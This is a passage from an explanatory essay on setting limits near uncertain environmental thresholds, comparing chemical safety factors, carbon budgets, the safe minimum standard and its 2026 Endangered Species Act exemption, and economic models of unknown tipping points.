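If rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, regulators divide that dose by 100 to set the acceptable dose for people. The result is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 70 kilograms. One factor of ten allows for the possibility that people are more sensitive than rats, and the other for people who are more sensitive than average. Regulators often divide by another ten if the animals received the chemical for only part of their lives, which would lower the 35 milligrams to 3.5.

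Lehman and Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed a hundredfold margin in 1954. Dourson and Stara (1983) list the reasons supporters gave for it: people differ in sensitivity, tests use few animals compared with the number of people exposed, intake is hard to estimate, and chemicals in the diet may strengthen one another's effects. Later writers suggested treating the 100 as two factors of ten, one for differences between species and one for differences between people. This leaves no separate allowance for mixtures, so if someone takes in thirty chemicals, each at its acceptable dose, the same two factors must also cover any joint effect.

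Regulators still use tenfold safety factors. Dourson and Stara describe how the Food and Drug Administration extended the approach to chemicals that lacked long-term studies. It is hard to judge whether ten is the right size. If the limits work, hardly anyone receives a dose near the harmful level, so nobody learns whether a factor of 20 would have protected people just as well.

The factor also has no stated probability of being large enough, and multiplying tens together makes that probability harder to guess. Suppose that for a typical chemical people are exactly as sensitive as rats, that a factor of 10 is enough for 95% of chemicals, and that the same holds for sensitive people compared with average ones. If the two differences are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a combined factor of 100 is enough for 99% of chemicals, and a factor of 26 would be enough for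 95%. Adding a third such difference, with its own factor of 10, would raise the coverage to 99.8%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how several cautious choices in a row can make a regulator much more cautious than intended. Since the 1990s, some toxicologists have proposed replacing the tens with probability distributions for reasons like this.

Poor data make the limit stricter in the fisheries formula, but a poor chemical study is more likely to produce a high "safe" starting dose. If a dose harms one rat in ten, a test on ten rats has a 35% chance of showing no harm, while a test on fifty has a 0.5% chance.

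Chemical regulators can at least find the harmful dose without harming people, by testing on animals. This answers the objection about past failures, but it also makes the method hard to copy where there is nothing comparable to test on, as with the Earth's ice sheets.

### Carbon budgets and chosen odds

Warming is close to proportional to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. Climate scientists can therefore estimate how much more people can emit before warming reaches a given level. Forster (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, gives the latest figures. The calculation is:

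remaining budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − future warming from other causes) / warming per tonne − adjustments

Warming averaged 1.24°C from 2016 to 2025, and gases other than carbon dioxide, together with airborne particles, are expected to add 0.10°C. That leaves 0.16°C before a limit of 1.5°C. At 0.45°C per 1,000 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, this allows about 360 gigatonnes from the middle of that decade. People had emitted 213 of those by the end of 2025, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost account for another 7. These rounded inputs give a remaining budget of about 140 gigatonnes, compared with the published figure of 130.

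That figure gives an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. A more cautious government can choose better odds and accept a smaller budget. The last column shows how long the 1.5°C budget would last at the 2025 rate of 42 gigatonnes a year.

| Chance of staying below the limit | Budget for 1.5°C from the start of 2026 (gigatonnes) | Budget for 2°C from the start of 2026 (gigatonnes) | Time until the 1.5°C budget runs out |
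|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 130 | 1,050 | 3.1 years |
| 67% | 80 | 860 | 1.9 years |
| 83% | 30 | 690 | 9 months |
| 90% | 10 | 600 | 3 months |

If emissions in 2026 have continued at the 2025 rate, they reached about 39 gigatonnes by early December, which means the budgets for an 83% and a 90% chance have already run out.

These odds cover only the uncertainty in how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide. The budgets assume, for example, that methane emissions fall by about half between 2020 and 2050. Depending on how well countries cut emissions other than carbon dioxide, the budget could be about 200 gigatonnes higher or lower, which is more than the entire 130 gigatonnes. When Forster's team included further uncertainties, some budgets for a high chance of staying below low temperature limits became negative, meaning that people would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air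 to get back below the limit.

Revisions to the science have also reduced the carbon budgets. The present budgets are about 370 gigatonnes smaller than those the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published for the period from 2020. Emissions since then account for about 250 gigatonnes of the reduction, and most of the remaining 120 or so comes from improved models and a higher estimate of warming so far. That remainder is about as large as the difference between the present budgets for a 50% and a 90% chance of staying below 1.5°C.

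Scientists can calculate these budgets before warming reaches 1.5°C by extending a steady relationship they have already observed. But 1.5°C is a limit that governments chose, not a point at which part of the climate system tips. Estimates of the Greenland ice sheet's threshold range from 0.8 to 3.4°C, so a budget with a 90% chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C does not have the same chance of saving the ice sheet.

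### One example, three limits

In the running example, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200, so someone who accepts a 10% chance of crossing it sets the limit at 110. The other two designs produce quite different limits if they start from 100.

| Design | Limit in the running example | What the buffer covers | Where the evidence of harm comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled to measurement error, as for fish | 85 if σ is 0.1, 72 if σ is 0.2 | Error in measuring the present total | Years in which stocks were small |
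| Fixed factor, as for chemicals | 10 with one factor of ten, 1 with two | Differences between species and between people, at unstated odds | Animals harmed in tests |
| Chosen probability, as for carbon | 110 at a 10% risk, 133 at a 33% risk | Whatever uncertainty the probabilities include | Models and past measurements |

The fisheries formula allows for error in measuring the total, but not for uncertainty about the threshold. If regulators could measure the total perfectly, σ would be zero and the limit would rise to 100, even if 100 were a poor guess at the threshold. The formula therefore suits a regulator who knows the threshold well but the current total badly. The reverse is true for carbon dioxide, because scientists measure its concentration very precisely but don't know what level would tip the ice sheets.

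Dividing the level that has so far proved safe by a fixed factor, such as 100, requires the least knowledge, but it makes sense only where people can do without most of the activity. A food company can often replace an additive or use a hundredth as much, but nobody could run a fishery or an energy system under a limit that strict.

Choosing a probability is the most transparent of the three methods, since anyone can see the risk and object to it. It is also the only one that directly uses what people know about the threshold. If there were an 80% chance that the threshold lay between 180 and 200, with the rest spread evenly below, the limit for a 10% risk would rise from 110 to 140. If the 80% lay between 100 and 120 instead, the limit would fall to 102.5. When the probabilities themselves are uncertain, as with the climate's tipping points, stating a 10% risk gives a false impression of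 precision.

A risk limit must also specify the period it covers. ICES aims for at most a 5% chance that a stock is below B<sub>lim</sub> in any one year. If a stock ran that risk every year for 20 years, and the years were independent, the chance of at least one bad year would be 64%. This may be tolerable for fish, because most stocks can recover from a bad year if fleets stop in time. With an irreversible threshold, the same yearly risk would make disaster more likely than not within 20 years. The 10% risk in the running example covers all time, provided that the threshold doesn't move and the total never rises above 110. If each new government treated 10% as a fresh allowance, the second would raise the limit from 110 to 119 and the third to about 127, and the overall risk would grow to 27%.

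## The safe minimum standard and its exception for intolerable cost

The formulas for fish, dolphins and chemicals leave out what people give up by keeping to the limit. The safe minimum standard takes this into account, but only when the cost is intolerable. In the running example, people would hold the total at 100 unless stopping there would be ruinous. Supporters have to explain why anyone should accept a minimum level for a resource without knowing the odds, and who decides when a cost is intolerable.

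### The critical zone

The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the safe minimum standard in *Resource Conservation* (1952) for renewable resources that people can deplete past the point of recovery, such as species, farmland and groundwater basins. He defined each resource's "critical zone" by the point below which a decline "cannot be reversed economically" (quoted in Seidl and Tisdell, *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*, 2000). A safe minimum standard keeps the resource out of that zone.

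The word "economically" matters because people may be able to restore a resource in principle, but only at a price nobody would pay. Economic irreversibility can therefore set in well before biological irreversibility. Economic irreversibility also depends on technology, what people want and their institutions. For example, a cheap way of flushing salt out of an aquifer would shrink its critical zone without any change in the geology.

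Ciriacy-Wantrup thought it was usually impractical to express the standard as a single quantity, so he preferred to specify practices or conditions. Many communities manage shared resources this way, for example by regulating when, where and how people may fish rather than how much they catch. For polluted rivers, he suggested keeping enough oxygen in the water for fish to live. Officials could apply that standard without putting a price on clean water.

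He argued for the standard on the grounds that a small cost now could prevent a very large loss later. Saving a species usually takes only a remnant population and some habitat, so he expected the cost to be low if people acted before the situation became desperate. Losing one species after another would permanently narrow a society's options. He didn't think anyone could calculate the best level of conservation under this much uncertainty, so he saw the economist's job as finding the cheapest way to stay out of the critical zone.

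### Bishop's game against nature

Richard Bishop, an agricultural economist, tried to give the standard a firmer basis in game theory. His main example in *The Economics of Endangered Species* (1977) was the California condor, a vulture with about 50 birds left at the time. Its last major nesting area was promising for oil, and drilling would almost certainly have wiped the species out. Nobody could say what the world would lose with the condor, since a species' uses may be discovered only later. American states, for example, had once paid bounties for killing horseshoe crabs, which medical researchers later found useful for detecting bacterial toxins.

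In a game against nature, society chooses an action without knowing which state of the world it faces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preserving a species costs 3 and that the species would provide the cure for a disease that may or may not appear. Without the cure, the disease would cause losses of 100.

| Choice | Loss if no disease appears | Loss if the disease appears | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
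| Preserve the species | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Let it go extinct | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Under the minimax rule, society chooses the action whose worst loss is smallest. Here that means preserving the species, and nobody needs to know how likely the disease is.

Bishop saw two problems with this rule. First, it is so cautious that if extinction could cost at most $300 million, society would have to spend up to $299,999,999 to prevent it, however unlikely the loss. Second, it assumes that people know the possible losses but not their probabilities, whereas nobody knows what an obscure species might one day be worth.

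An exception for high costs eases both problems. In *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978), Bishop said society should avoid extinction unless the social costs are unacceptably large. Later writers usually credit him with this exception, but his 1977 paper traces it to Ciriacy-Wantrup's own later work, which compared the decision to insuring a house. Most owners buy fire insurance when it is cheap and accept the risk when it costs too much. The less preservation costs, the less society needs to know about the possible loss to be confident that preservation is worthwhile.

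### The same stakes, the opposite advice

Ready and Bishop showed in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard* (1991) that an equally plausible game reverses the recommendation. In that game, the disease is already here, and people don't know whether the species holds a cure.

| Choice | Loss if it holds no cure | Loss if it holds a cure | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the species | 103 | 3 | 103 |
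| Let it go extinct | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Society can still pay 3 for a chance to avoid a loss of 100, but the minimax rule now favours extinction. Ready and Bishop concluded that game theory could not justify the safe minimum standard.

The second table is the first with 100 added to both losses in the left-hand column. Society suffers that extra loss whatever it does, so it shouldn't affect the decision. Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*, objected to the minimax rule partly because it violates a condition proposed by the mathematician John Milnor, under which adding the same amount to every option's loss in one state of the world must not change the choice.

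Palmini preferred to minimize the largest regret, the difference between the loss people suffer and the smallest loss they could have suffered in the same state of the world. In both games, preserving a species that turns out to be useless brings a regret of 3, and losing one that would have provided the cure brings a regret of 97, so society preserves the species. With these payoffs, it would do so as long as preservation cost less than 50, half of what is at stake. The rule therefore includes the exception for high costs, and Palmini accepted that the standard is not absolute.

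This resolves the contradiction, but the standard still depends on judgments about probability. If people knew the chance p that the species would be needed, preserving it would reduce the average loss whenever it cost less than 100p. Following the minimax rule means acting as if p were 1 in the first game and 0 in the second, while minimizing regret means acting as if p were one half.

Minimizing the largest regret can also give odd results when there are more than two options. If the first game also included a gamble that gains 200 if no disease appears and loses 300 if one does, the largest regrets would be 203 for preservation, 200 for extinction and 297 for the gamble. Society would then switch from preserving the species to letting it die out, even though the only change is a new option that it doesn't take.

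Michael Farmer and Alan Randall defended the standard in 1998 without relying on a game. According to *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems* (Margolis and Nævdal, 2004), they argued that people with different moral views often include such a standard in the agreements they negotiate. For example, someone who weighs costs and benefits might accept a minimum as protection against miscalculation. Someone who believes in a duty to other species might accept an exception for severe hardship in return for that minimum.

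This explains why a rule and its exception might appear together even though neither side would have designed them that way. It is weaker as a justification, because a popular agreement can still set the minimum at the wrong level. Seidl and Tisdell add that some people lose from such agreements without having had a say, and that in practice the majority often imposes the final choice.

### When it pays to stop at the edge

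Margolis and Nævdal asked when a planner who simply maximizes benefits minus costs would stop exactly where the risk begins. Like the model of Sureth and colleagues, theirs tracks a stock of pollution, but nature removes a fixed share δ of the stock each year. There is no danger below a certain level of pollution. Above that level, a catastrophe may strike in any year, and the chance rises as the stock grows. Crossing the level therefore only creates a risk of catastrophe, whereas crossing the threshold in the running example triggers one.

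Their condition for stopping at the line can be written as

A ≥ K + r(r + δ)m / λ

Here A is the yearly loss after a catastrophe, K is the yearly cost of holding pollution at the line, m is the cost of the last unit of yearly emissions cut to hold it there, and r is the discount rate. The most important term is λ, the rate at which the yearly chance of catastrophe rises as pollution first exceeds the line.

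Suppose K is 1, m is 2, r is 3% and δ is 2%. If the yearly risk starts to rise by 0.1 percentage points per unit of pollution, stopping at the line is best when the catastrophe would cause a loss of at least 4 a year. If the risk rises a tenth as fast, the loss must be at least 31 a year. If λ is zero, no finite loss is large enough, because the first small step beyond the line brings a benefit and almost no risk, so the planner takes it.

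The planner doesn't need exact values of A and λ, only lower bounds that satisfy the condition. Justifying a stop at the line can therefore take less information than working out how far beyond it to go. Margolis and Nævdal present this result as the first demonstration that ordinary welfare maximization can lead to a safe minimum standard.

The result is less helpful when people don't know where the line is. Margolis and Nævdal suggest using the lowest place it could be and adjusting the risk accordingly. But if the line is as uncertain as the threshold in the running example, then at a total of 101 there is only a 1% chance that people have crossed it, and if they have, they are past it by half a unit on average. The combined risk starts from a slope of zero, so by the paper's condition the planner should go at least slightly past 100. Their argument for stopping at the edge is strongest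 when the edge is known, or when danger rises sharply just past the lowest place it could be.

Laws can create thresholds of this kind. Under the US Clean Air Act, local authorities risk losing control over economic development if pollution exceeds a federal limit. Margolis and Nævdal point out that stopping at the limit may be the best policy for a state regulator even if the federal government was wrong to set it there.

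### Deciding what is intolerable

None of these arguments gives a figure for an intolerable cost. Bishop thought that economists could estimate the cost and put it in perspective, but that society had to decide how much the present generation should give up for later ones. He estimated that saving the condor would cost less than $3 million a year, perhaps 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum. That was as much as $60,000 a year for each bird. Both comparisons are correct, but the cost seems much smaller beside spending on chewing gum than it does per bird.

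Whether a cost is tolerable also depends on who bears it. A cost that is small for a nation can ruin a village that has to stop using the forest it depends on. Seidl and Tisdell cite the economist Ulrich Hampicke, who argued that in poor countries a fairer distribution of wealth would often make the cost of conservation acceptable.

Costs can accumulate just as harms do. An early critic asked Bishop what it would cost to save every threatened species. Bishop replied that the condor was unusually expensive to save because it nested on land that might have oil beneath it, and that most species would cost far less. That is plausible, but a government that judges each case separately could accept hundreds of costs that are each tolerable but intolerable in total. It could also grant hundreds of reasonable exceptions and lose most of what the standard was supposed to protect.

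### The Endangered Species Act and its exemption committee

United States law sets a safe minimum standard for protecting species, with an exception. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids federal agencies from taking actions likely to jeopardize a listed species. In 1978, the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish called the snail darter, ruling that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost". Congress responded by creating the Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the "God Squad", a group of senior officials who can grant exemptions even if a species could die out as a result.

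The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) sets out the usual test. The committee must find that the project has no reasonable and prudent alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, and that it matters to a whole region or the nation. The applicant must also have followed the rules in good faith. If the committee grants the exemption, it requires reasonable measures to limit the harm. The test is therefore closer to a cost-benefit comparison that few projects qualify for, and it doesn't require a finding that protection would be intolerable.

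Before 2026, the committee had granted only two exemptions, one in 1979 and one in 1992. It refused to exempt the Tennessee dam because it judged the project a poor investment, even though the dam was almost complete. Congress then passed a separate law to let the dam go ahead. The rarity of exemptions fits Ciriacy-Wantrup's expectation that protection is usually cheap. Exemptions may also be rare because the test is hard to meet and because developers abandoned some projects before they reached the committee.

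The Act also allows for costs when the government designates critical habitat. Officials may leave out an area if the benefits of doing so outweigh those of including it, unless this would cause the species to go extinct. Robert Berrens and colleagues (1998) used habitat for endangered fish in the Colorado and Virgin River basins as case studies of the safe minimum standard, and looked at the costs to the regional economies. Officials can measure such costs, but the result depends on the region they choose, because a loss that is small for the economy of several states may be severe for one farming county.

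The committee met again on March 31, 2026, and exempted all federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. It acted under a separate clause from the ordinary test, which requires it to grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds one necessary for national security. In a letter from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that lawsuits under the Act threatened to halt production in the Gulf.

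All six committee members voted for the exemption, saying they had no discretion to do otherwise (E&E News, *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections*). The meeting lasted about 15 minutes (Oil & Gas Journal, *Oil, gas industry secures Endangered Species Act exemption in Gulf of Mexico*). In its order, the committee concluded that the usual standards did not apply (Federal Register, *Endangered Species Committee*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service considers the law unclear on whether the committee still has to follow the full process.

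The Rice's whale lives in the Gulf, and the government's latest assessment, from 2022, estimated that 51 remained. The National Marine Fisheries Service found in 2025 that oil and gas activity could jeopardize the species' survival without precautions, such as measures to keep ships from hitting the whales. Under the US formula for marine mammals, with the default values for an endangered whale, a population of 51 could withstand about one human-caused death every ten years.

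The ordinary test would probably have blocked this exemption. The fisheries service had found precautions that allowed drilling to continue, and companies had been following them, so the committee would have struggled to show that there was no reasonable alternative. In Earthjustice's *Gulf Environmental Groups Sue Trump Administration*, the plaintiffs in one lawsuit say that the Act had never led the government to deny an oil or gas permit. In his letter, Hegseth wrote about what the lawsuits might do in future, and complained that they diverted officials from approving permits and led to tighter restrictions. The committee didn't have to decide whether these costs were large enough to justify risking the whale.

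The order keeps the protective measures already in the oil and gas programme, but frees the agencies from the duty not to jeopardize a species. It covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029, and a lease can run for 40 years. Opponents have challenged the exemption in several federal courts. In June, a judge dismissed a separate case about the 2025 analysis because the exemption had made it moot (Farah, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*, 2026). The administration has also proposed four rule changes that would make it easier to consider economic issues when protecting species (National Geographic, *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife*, 2026).

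The effect of an exception depends heavily on its procedure. The ordinary route requires evidence about alternatives and benefits, and the committee can refuse the exception. Under the national security clause, one official's finding is enough to grant it, regardless of what protection would have cost.

### A floor or a warning flag

Seidl and Tisdell think economists lost Ciriacy-Wantrup's point when they began treating the standard as an addition to cost-benefit analysis. Some later writers use it to flag effects an analyst might otherwise overlook, then decide by comparing costs and benefits as usual. Others assume that scientists can calculate the threshold and that people can safely go right up to it. Ciriacy-Wantrup introduced the standard because he thought such calculations were unreliable, and he wanted society to choose the floor first.

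In practice, the safe minimum standard can differ little from cost-benefit analysis. Bishop compared it with a cautious form of that analysis developed by John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher, who gave preservation the benefit of the doubt because some of its benefits, such as the value of keeping options open, couldn't be measured. He concluded that under either approach, society should allow development only if the measurable cost of preventing extinction is unacceptably large. But under the safe minimum standard, the developer has to justify breaking it, and someone defending a species doesn't have to prove what it is worth.

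Seidl and Tisdell are right about what Ciriacy-Wantrup intended, but his version works best when protection is cheap. They acknowledge that protection may now cost much more than it did in the 1950s, when most conservation problems were local. They would prefer communities to set standards through discussion, but admit that this provides no precise rule. When a standard is expensive to meet, people have to compare its cost with something, whether or not they call the comparison a cost-benefit analysis.

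### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a broader rule about acting before the evidence is complete. It dates from the 1970s and appears in many treaties and laws. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Principle 15 does not specify how much protection is enough.

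Stricter versions require whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe. Critics object that nobody can prove complete safety. Seidl and Tisdell answer that a law can put the burden of proof on the developer without requiring certainty, much as courts apply different standards of proof in different cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a more difficult objection, that giving up an activity can also be dangerous. Banning a pesticide may protect a river but reduce a harvest, so a rule against all serious risks could forbid both using the pesticide and banning it.

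The safe minimum standard is narrower than the precautionary principle because it applies only to renewable resources that people could destroy irreversibly. It is also more specific, since it requires people to preserve a minimum level of the resource and, in Bishop's version, allows an exception when the cost is too high. A government could follow the Rio principle by adopting such a standard, or by using a tax, a temporary ban or more monitoring.

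## Weighing the benefit of more activity against the chance of crossing

The precautionary principle does not specify how much activity people should give up. Many economists would decide by comparing the benefit of one more unit of activity with the harm it is likely to cause, without giving special status to the safe end of the zone of uncertainty.

### From a cliff to a slope

A known threshold is like the edge of a cliff, because the last step before it is harmless and the next one is a disaster. Managers who are very unsure where the threshold lies face "more of a hill slope", the economist David Pannell writes in *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making*, on his blog Pannell Discussions. He imagines a threshold at 0.5 on some scale. If managers know this, keeping the variable from rising from 0.49 to 0.51 prevents a certain disaster. If 0.5 is only their best guess and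 they are very unsure of it, the same effort lowers the chance of disaster by just 4 percentage points.

On a slope, people can weigh each step. They should go on as long as a further unit brings more than it puts at risk, and stop where

benefit of one more unit = added chance of crossing × loss from crossing

To apply this to the running example, suppose that people choose the total once and keep the benefits of the activity whether or not they cross the threshold. The benefit of one more unit at a total of S is 4 − 0.02S, so units become less valuable as the total grows, and beyond 200 they are worth nothing. Crossing the threshold causes a loss of 150, measured on the same scale. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200, each unit in that range adds a 1 in 100 chance of losing 150, which is an expected loss of 1.5:

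4 − 0.02S = 1.5, so S = 125

The best limit is therefore 125, with a 25% chance of catastrophe. That much risk is acceptable here because a loss of 150 is modest compared with the activity's total worth, which is 400 if people carry it all the way to 200. If the loss were 200 or more, each unit past 100 would have an expected loss of at least 2, which is more than any of those units is worth. The best limit would then be 100, and the economists' rule would give the same limit as the planetary boundaries.

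Even with a loss of 150, choosing 125 over 100 makes little difference. The extra 25 units bring a benefit of 43.75 and an expected loss of 37.5, a net gain of 6.25 on top of the 300 that people get by stopping at 100. Knowing exactly where the threshold lies would be worth about 60 on average, because people could then go right up to it. Research could therefore be worth roughly ten times as much as the decision to enter the zone of uncertainty, if researchers can locate the threshold without crossing it.

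Averaging makes a 25% chance of losing 150 equivalent to a certain loss of 37.5, but many people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid the risk. Pannell tested how much this matters by giving extra weight to bad outcomes in a numerical example. The best level of protective effort rose only from 0.75 to 0.8. Thomas Brinsmead, a reader of the blog, replied that the rise was this small only because the loss was about as large as the benefits. He pointed out that someone picking berries near a cliff in fog will stay well back from where the edge might be, because a few more berries aren't worth a fall. Pannell answered that a larger loss moves the best choice further from the threshold in his model too. They disagreed mainly about how often such extreme losses occur in practice.

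### How more uncertainty can mean less caution

Under the economists' rule, knowing less about a threshold is a reason to stay further from it, but only up to a point. In the table, the central estimate and the loss both stay at 150, and only the range in which the threshold may lie changes.

| Where the threshold may lie | Expected loss from each unit within the range | Best limit | Chance of crossing |
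|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | – | 150 | 0% |
| 140 to 160 | 7.5 | 140 | 0% |
| 109 to 191 | 1.8 | 109 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | 1.5 | 125 | 25% |
| 75 to 225 | 1 | 150 | 50% |
| 50 to 250 | 0.75 | 162.5 | 56% |

If the threshold lies somewhere in a narrow range, each unit of activity within that range is so risky that people should stop at the lower end. Widening the range slightly moves that end down, so they should stop sooner. In a wide range, the risk is spread over so many units that giving up any one of them adds very little safety. Someone who thinks the threshold lies between 50 and 250 would have to give up everything above 50 to be safe, which isn't worthwhile if the loss from crossing is only 150.

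Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, found the same rise and fall in precaution in a model of a polluted lake. Some phosphorus stays in the lake from one year to the next, people and nature add more, and chance events raise or lower the amount. If the total passes a threshold, the lake itself releases more phosphorus. A manager who is almost sure the threshold is far away has no reason to make extra cuts in pollution. With more doubt, extra cuts become worthwhile because they may keep the lake clear. But if the threshold could be almost anywhere, a cut changes the chance of crossing too little to justify its cost.

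Tsur and Zemel concluded that more uncertainty about the threshold always makes a manager more careful. Brozović and Schlenker explain that more uncertainty means a higher hazard in Tsur and Zemel's models, but in their own lake model it can also lower the chance of changing from one state to the other. Their lake can recover, whereas crossing in the running example is final, so the effect doesn't depend on whether people can undo the damage.

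*Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold* (2011), the published version of the work, suggests that regulators may disagree partly because they place the threshold in different ranges. Some want deep cuts until scientists know more, while others want no costly cuts until then. In the running example, a regulator who places the threshold between 109 and 191 recommends a limit of 109, and one who places it between 50 and 250 recommends 162.5, even if they agree about everything else. New research can also move the limit either way. Narrowing the range from 50–250 to 100–200 lowers the limit from 162.5 to 125, and narrowing it again to 140–160 raises it to 140.

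This result means that a company that wants a high limit could gain by exaggerating the uncertainty. But the result also depends on holding the loss from crossing at 150, and people who can't say whether the threshold is nearer to 50 or 250 may not know how large that loss would be either. With that range, a loss of 600 or more lowers the limit to 50, the safe end of the range.

### Lasting hazards and fixed thresholds

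The discussion so far has covered a total that people choose once. If they can change it over time, the best policy depends on whether danger continues while the total stays the same. Economists have two standard models of this, which lead to opposite recommendations about a total that people have already reached.

In a hazard-rate model, the danger lasts for as long as the total stays high. If a total of 125 carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, staying there for a century carries a 63% risk. A safe record doesn't make the next year any safer, just as thirty years without an accident at an ageing nuclear plant don't rule one out tomorrow. People can reduce the danger only by lowering the total. *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976) uses radioactive pollution from a nuclear plant as an example of a catastrophe that temporarily lowers welfare.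 It also covers irreversible catastrophes, such as accidentally using up a resource that has no substitute.

That second example is closer to an unknown-threshold model, in which the danger comes only from going higher than before. Liski and Salanié trace this approach to the economist Murray Kemp, who asked in 1976 how fast to eat a cake of unknown size. Tsur and Zemel later applied it to natural resources. If people have reached 125 and seen no catastrophe, they can stay there forever without risk, and lowering the total would only sacrifice benefits.

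Suppose now that people raise the total gradually and notice any crossing at once, and that crossing leaves them 150 worse off than stopping where they are. At a safe total of S, the hazard is 1 / (200 − S), so they should stop where

4 − 0.02S = 150 / (200 − S)

which gives a limit of about 113. This is lower than the 125 they would choose in one go. A person who chooses 125 at the outset reckons that the threshold may already lie below, say, 110, in which case the last 15 units do no further harm. A person who has reached 113 safely knows that there is still a catastrophe to avoid.

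People who start below 113 should therefore go up to 113 and stop, but those who inherit a safe total of 150 should stay there. Tsur and Zemel were the first to derive this pattern, in which every safe total across an interval is a good place to stop. Two countries with identical values and knowledge can thus have different best limits because one took greater risks in the past and was lucky. Diekert finds that users of a shared resource should push beyond the safe level at most once, because a safe step gives no sign of how near the threshold is.

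How much caution a possible collapse justifies also depends on what people would lose. According to Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2011), in *Optimal management with potential regime shifts*, earlier studies of resources that collapse entirely disagreed about whether the threat should make people more cautious. A possible collapse is a reason to protect the stock, but also a reason to harvest it before it disappears. Polasky and colleagues found that managers should unambiguously keep a larger stock when the shift changes how the stock grows and they can influence its probability.

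### What an unknown threshold adds to a carbon tax

In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) applied the unknown-threshold approach to climate policy. They added a possible tipping point to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate, and calculated the carbon tax that would maximize welfare. An earlier version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), gives detailed figures. In its main case, the threshold is equally likely to lie at any temperature between the highest reached so far and 4.27°C of warming, with an average of 2.5°C.

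The study considered two kinds of damage from crossing the threshold. Temperature could respond more strongly to carbon dioxide, so that doubling the concentration eventually caused up to 6°C of warming instead of 3°C. Alternatively, oceans, soils and forests could remove carbon dioxide from the air up to 75% more slowly. Without a tipping point, the best tax in 2015 was about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The most severe versions of the two threats raised it to $13.50 and $14 respectively. Later versions of the DICE model tend to give higher carbon prices, so the increase of around 40% is more informative than the dollar amounts.

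The best peak temperature fell from 3.3°C to between 2.8 and 3.0°C when the possible shift was a stronger temperature response, and to between 3.0 and 3.2°C when it was weaker carbon absorption. Most of the increase in the tax came from the chance that further emissions would trigger the shift, rather than from the need to prepare for its consequences.

The recommended policy is still far from safe. Under the odds in the main case, limiting warming to 2.8°C instead of 3.3°C lowers the chance of crossing the threshold only from 73% to 58%. The policy resembles the bottom row of the table, where the threshold could lie almost anywhere and full safety would require giving up too much. As in the table, a wider range of possible thresholds weakened the case for action. When Lemoine and Traeger raised the top of the range towards 9°C, the best policy approached the one without a tipping point.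 When they lowered it to 3°C, the tax rose to as much as $16.50 and warming peaked just above 2.5°C.

They also found that warming is hard to stop at a chosen level. In a version where temperature responded to carbon dioxide at once, the best policy held warming for most of a century at the highest level already shown to be safe. With a realistic delay, temperature continues to rise after emissions start to fall, and peaks only once the carbon dioxide concentration is falling. Today's emissions can therefore push the climate over a threshold decades later. But the model still assumes that everyone would know as soon as the threshold was crossed.

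### When a crossing stays hidden

Liski and Salanié object that both standard approaches assume away the most important uncertainty, which is whether people have already triggered a catastrophe. In their interpretation, a hazard-rate model describes a catastrophe that people have already triggered and that will eventually occur, while an unknown-threshold model describes people who are certain they have triggered nothing. In reality people are often in between, with a legacy (the probability that past activity has already triggered the catastrophe) between 0 and 100%.

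The legacy depends on when people raised the total as well as how far they raised it. In the earlier example, with an average delay of 50 years, a sudden jump from 100 to 130 left a legacy of 30%. If the total had instead risen steadily to 130 over the past 50 years without a catastrophe, the legacy would be about 21%, because a catastrophe triggered early in that period might already have appeared.

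The legacy declines as long as the total stays at or below its previous peak, but exceeding that peak adds new risk and can raise the legacy again. Reducing the total can't stop a catastrophe that has already been triggered, though it may reduce the harm when the catastrophe occurs.

Liski and Salanié use two hypothetical totals to work out the best response. Q<sub>E</sub> is where people would stop increasing the total if they knew that they had triggered nothing. Q<sub>D</sub> is the total they would aim for if they knew that a catastrophe was coming. With M for the benefit of one more unit, h for the hazard and L for the loss, these totals satisfy:

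- at Q<sub>E</sub>: M = k × h × L
- at Q<sub>D</sub>: M = k × L′

L′ is the extra loss caused by having one more unit in place when the catastrophe occurs. The factor k accounts for delay, since people who discount the future give less weight to later losses. It equals a / (a + r), where a is the yearly chance that a triggered catastrophe occurs and r is the discount rate. With an average delay of 50 years and a discount rate of 2%, k is one half. A loss of 150 then counts as 75, and the limit in the running example rises from 113 to 139.

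For a legacy π between the two extremes, people who stop increasing the total should do so where

M = k × [(1 − π) × h × L + π × L′]

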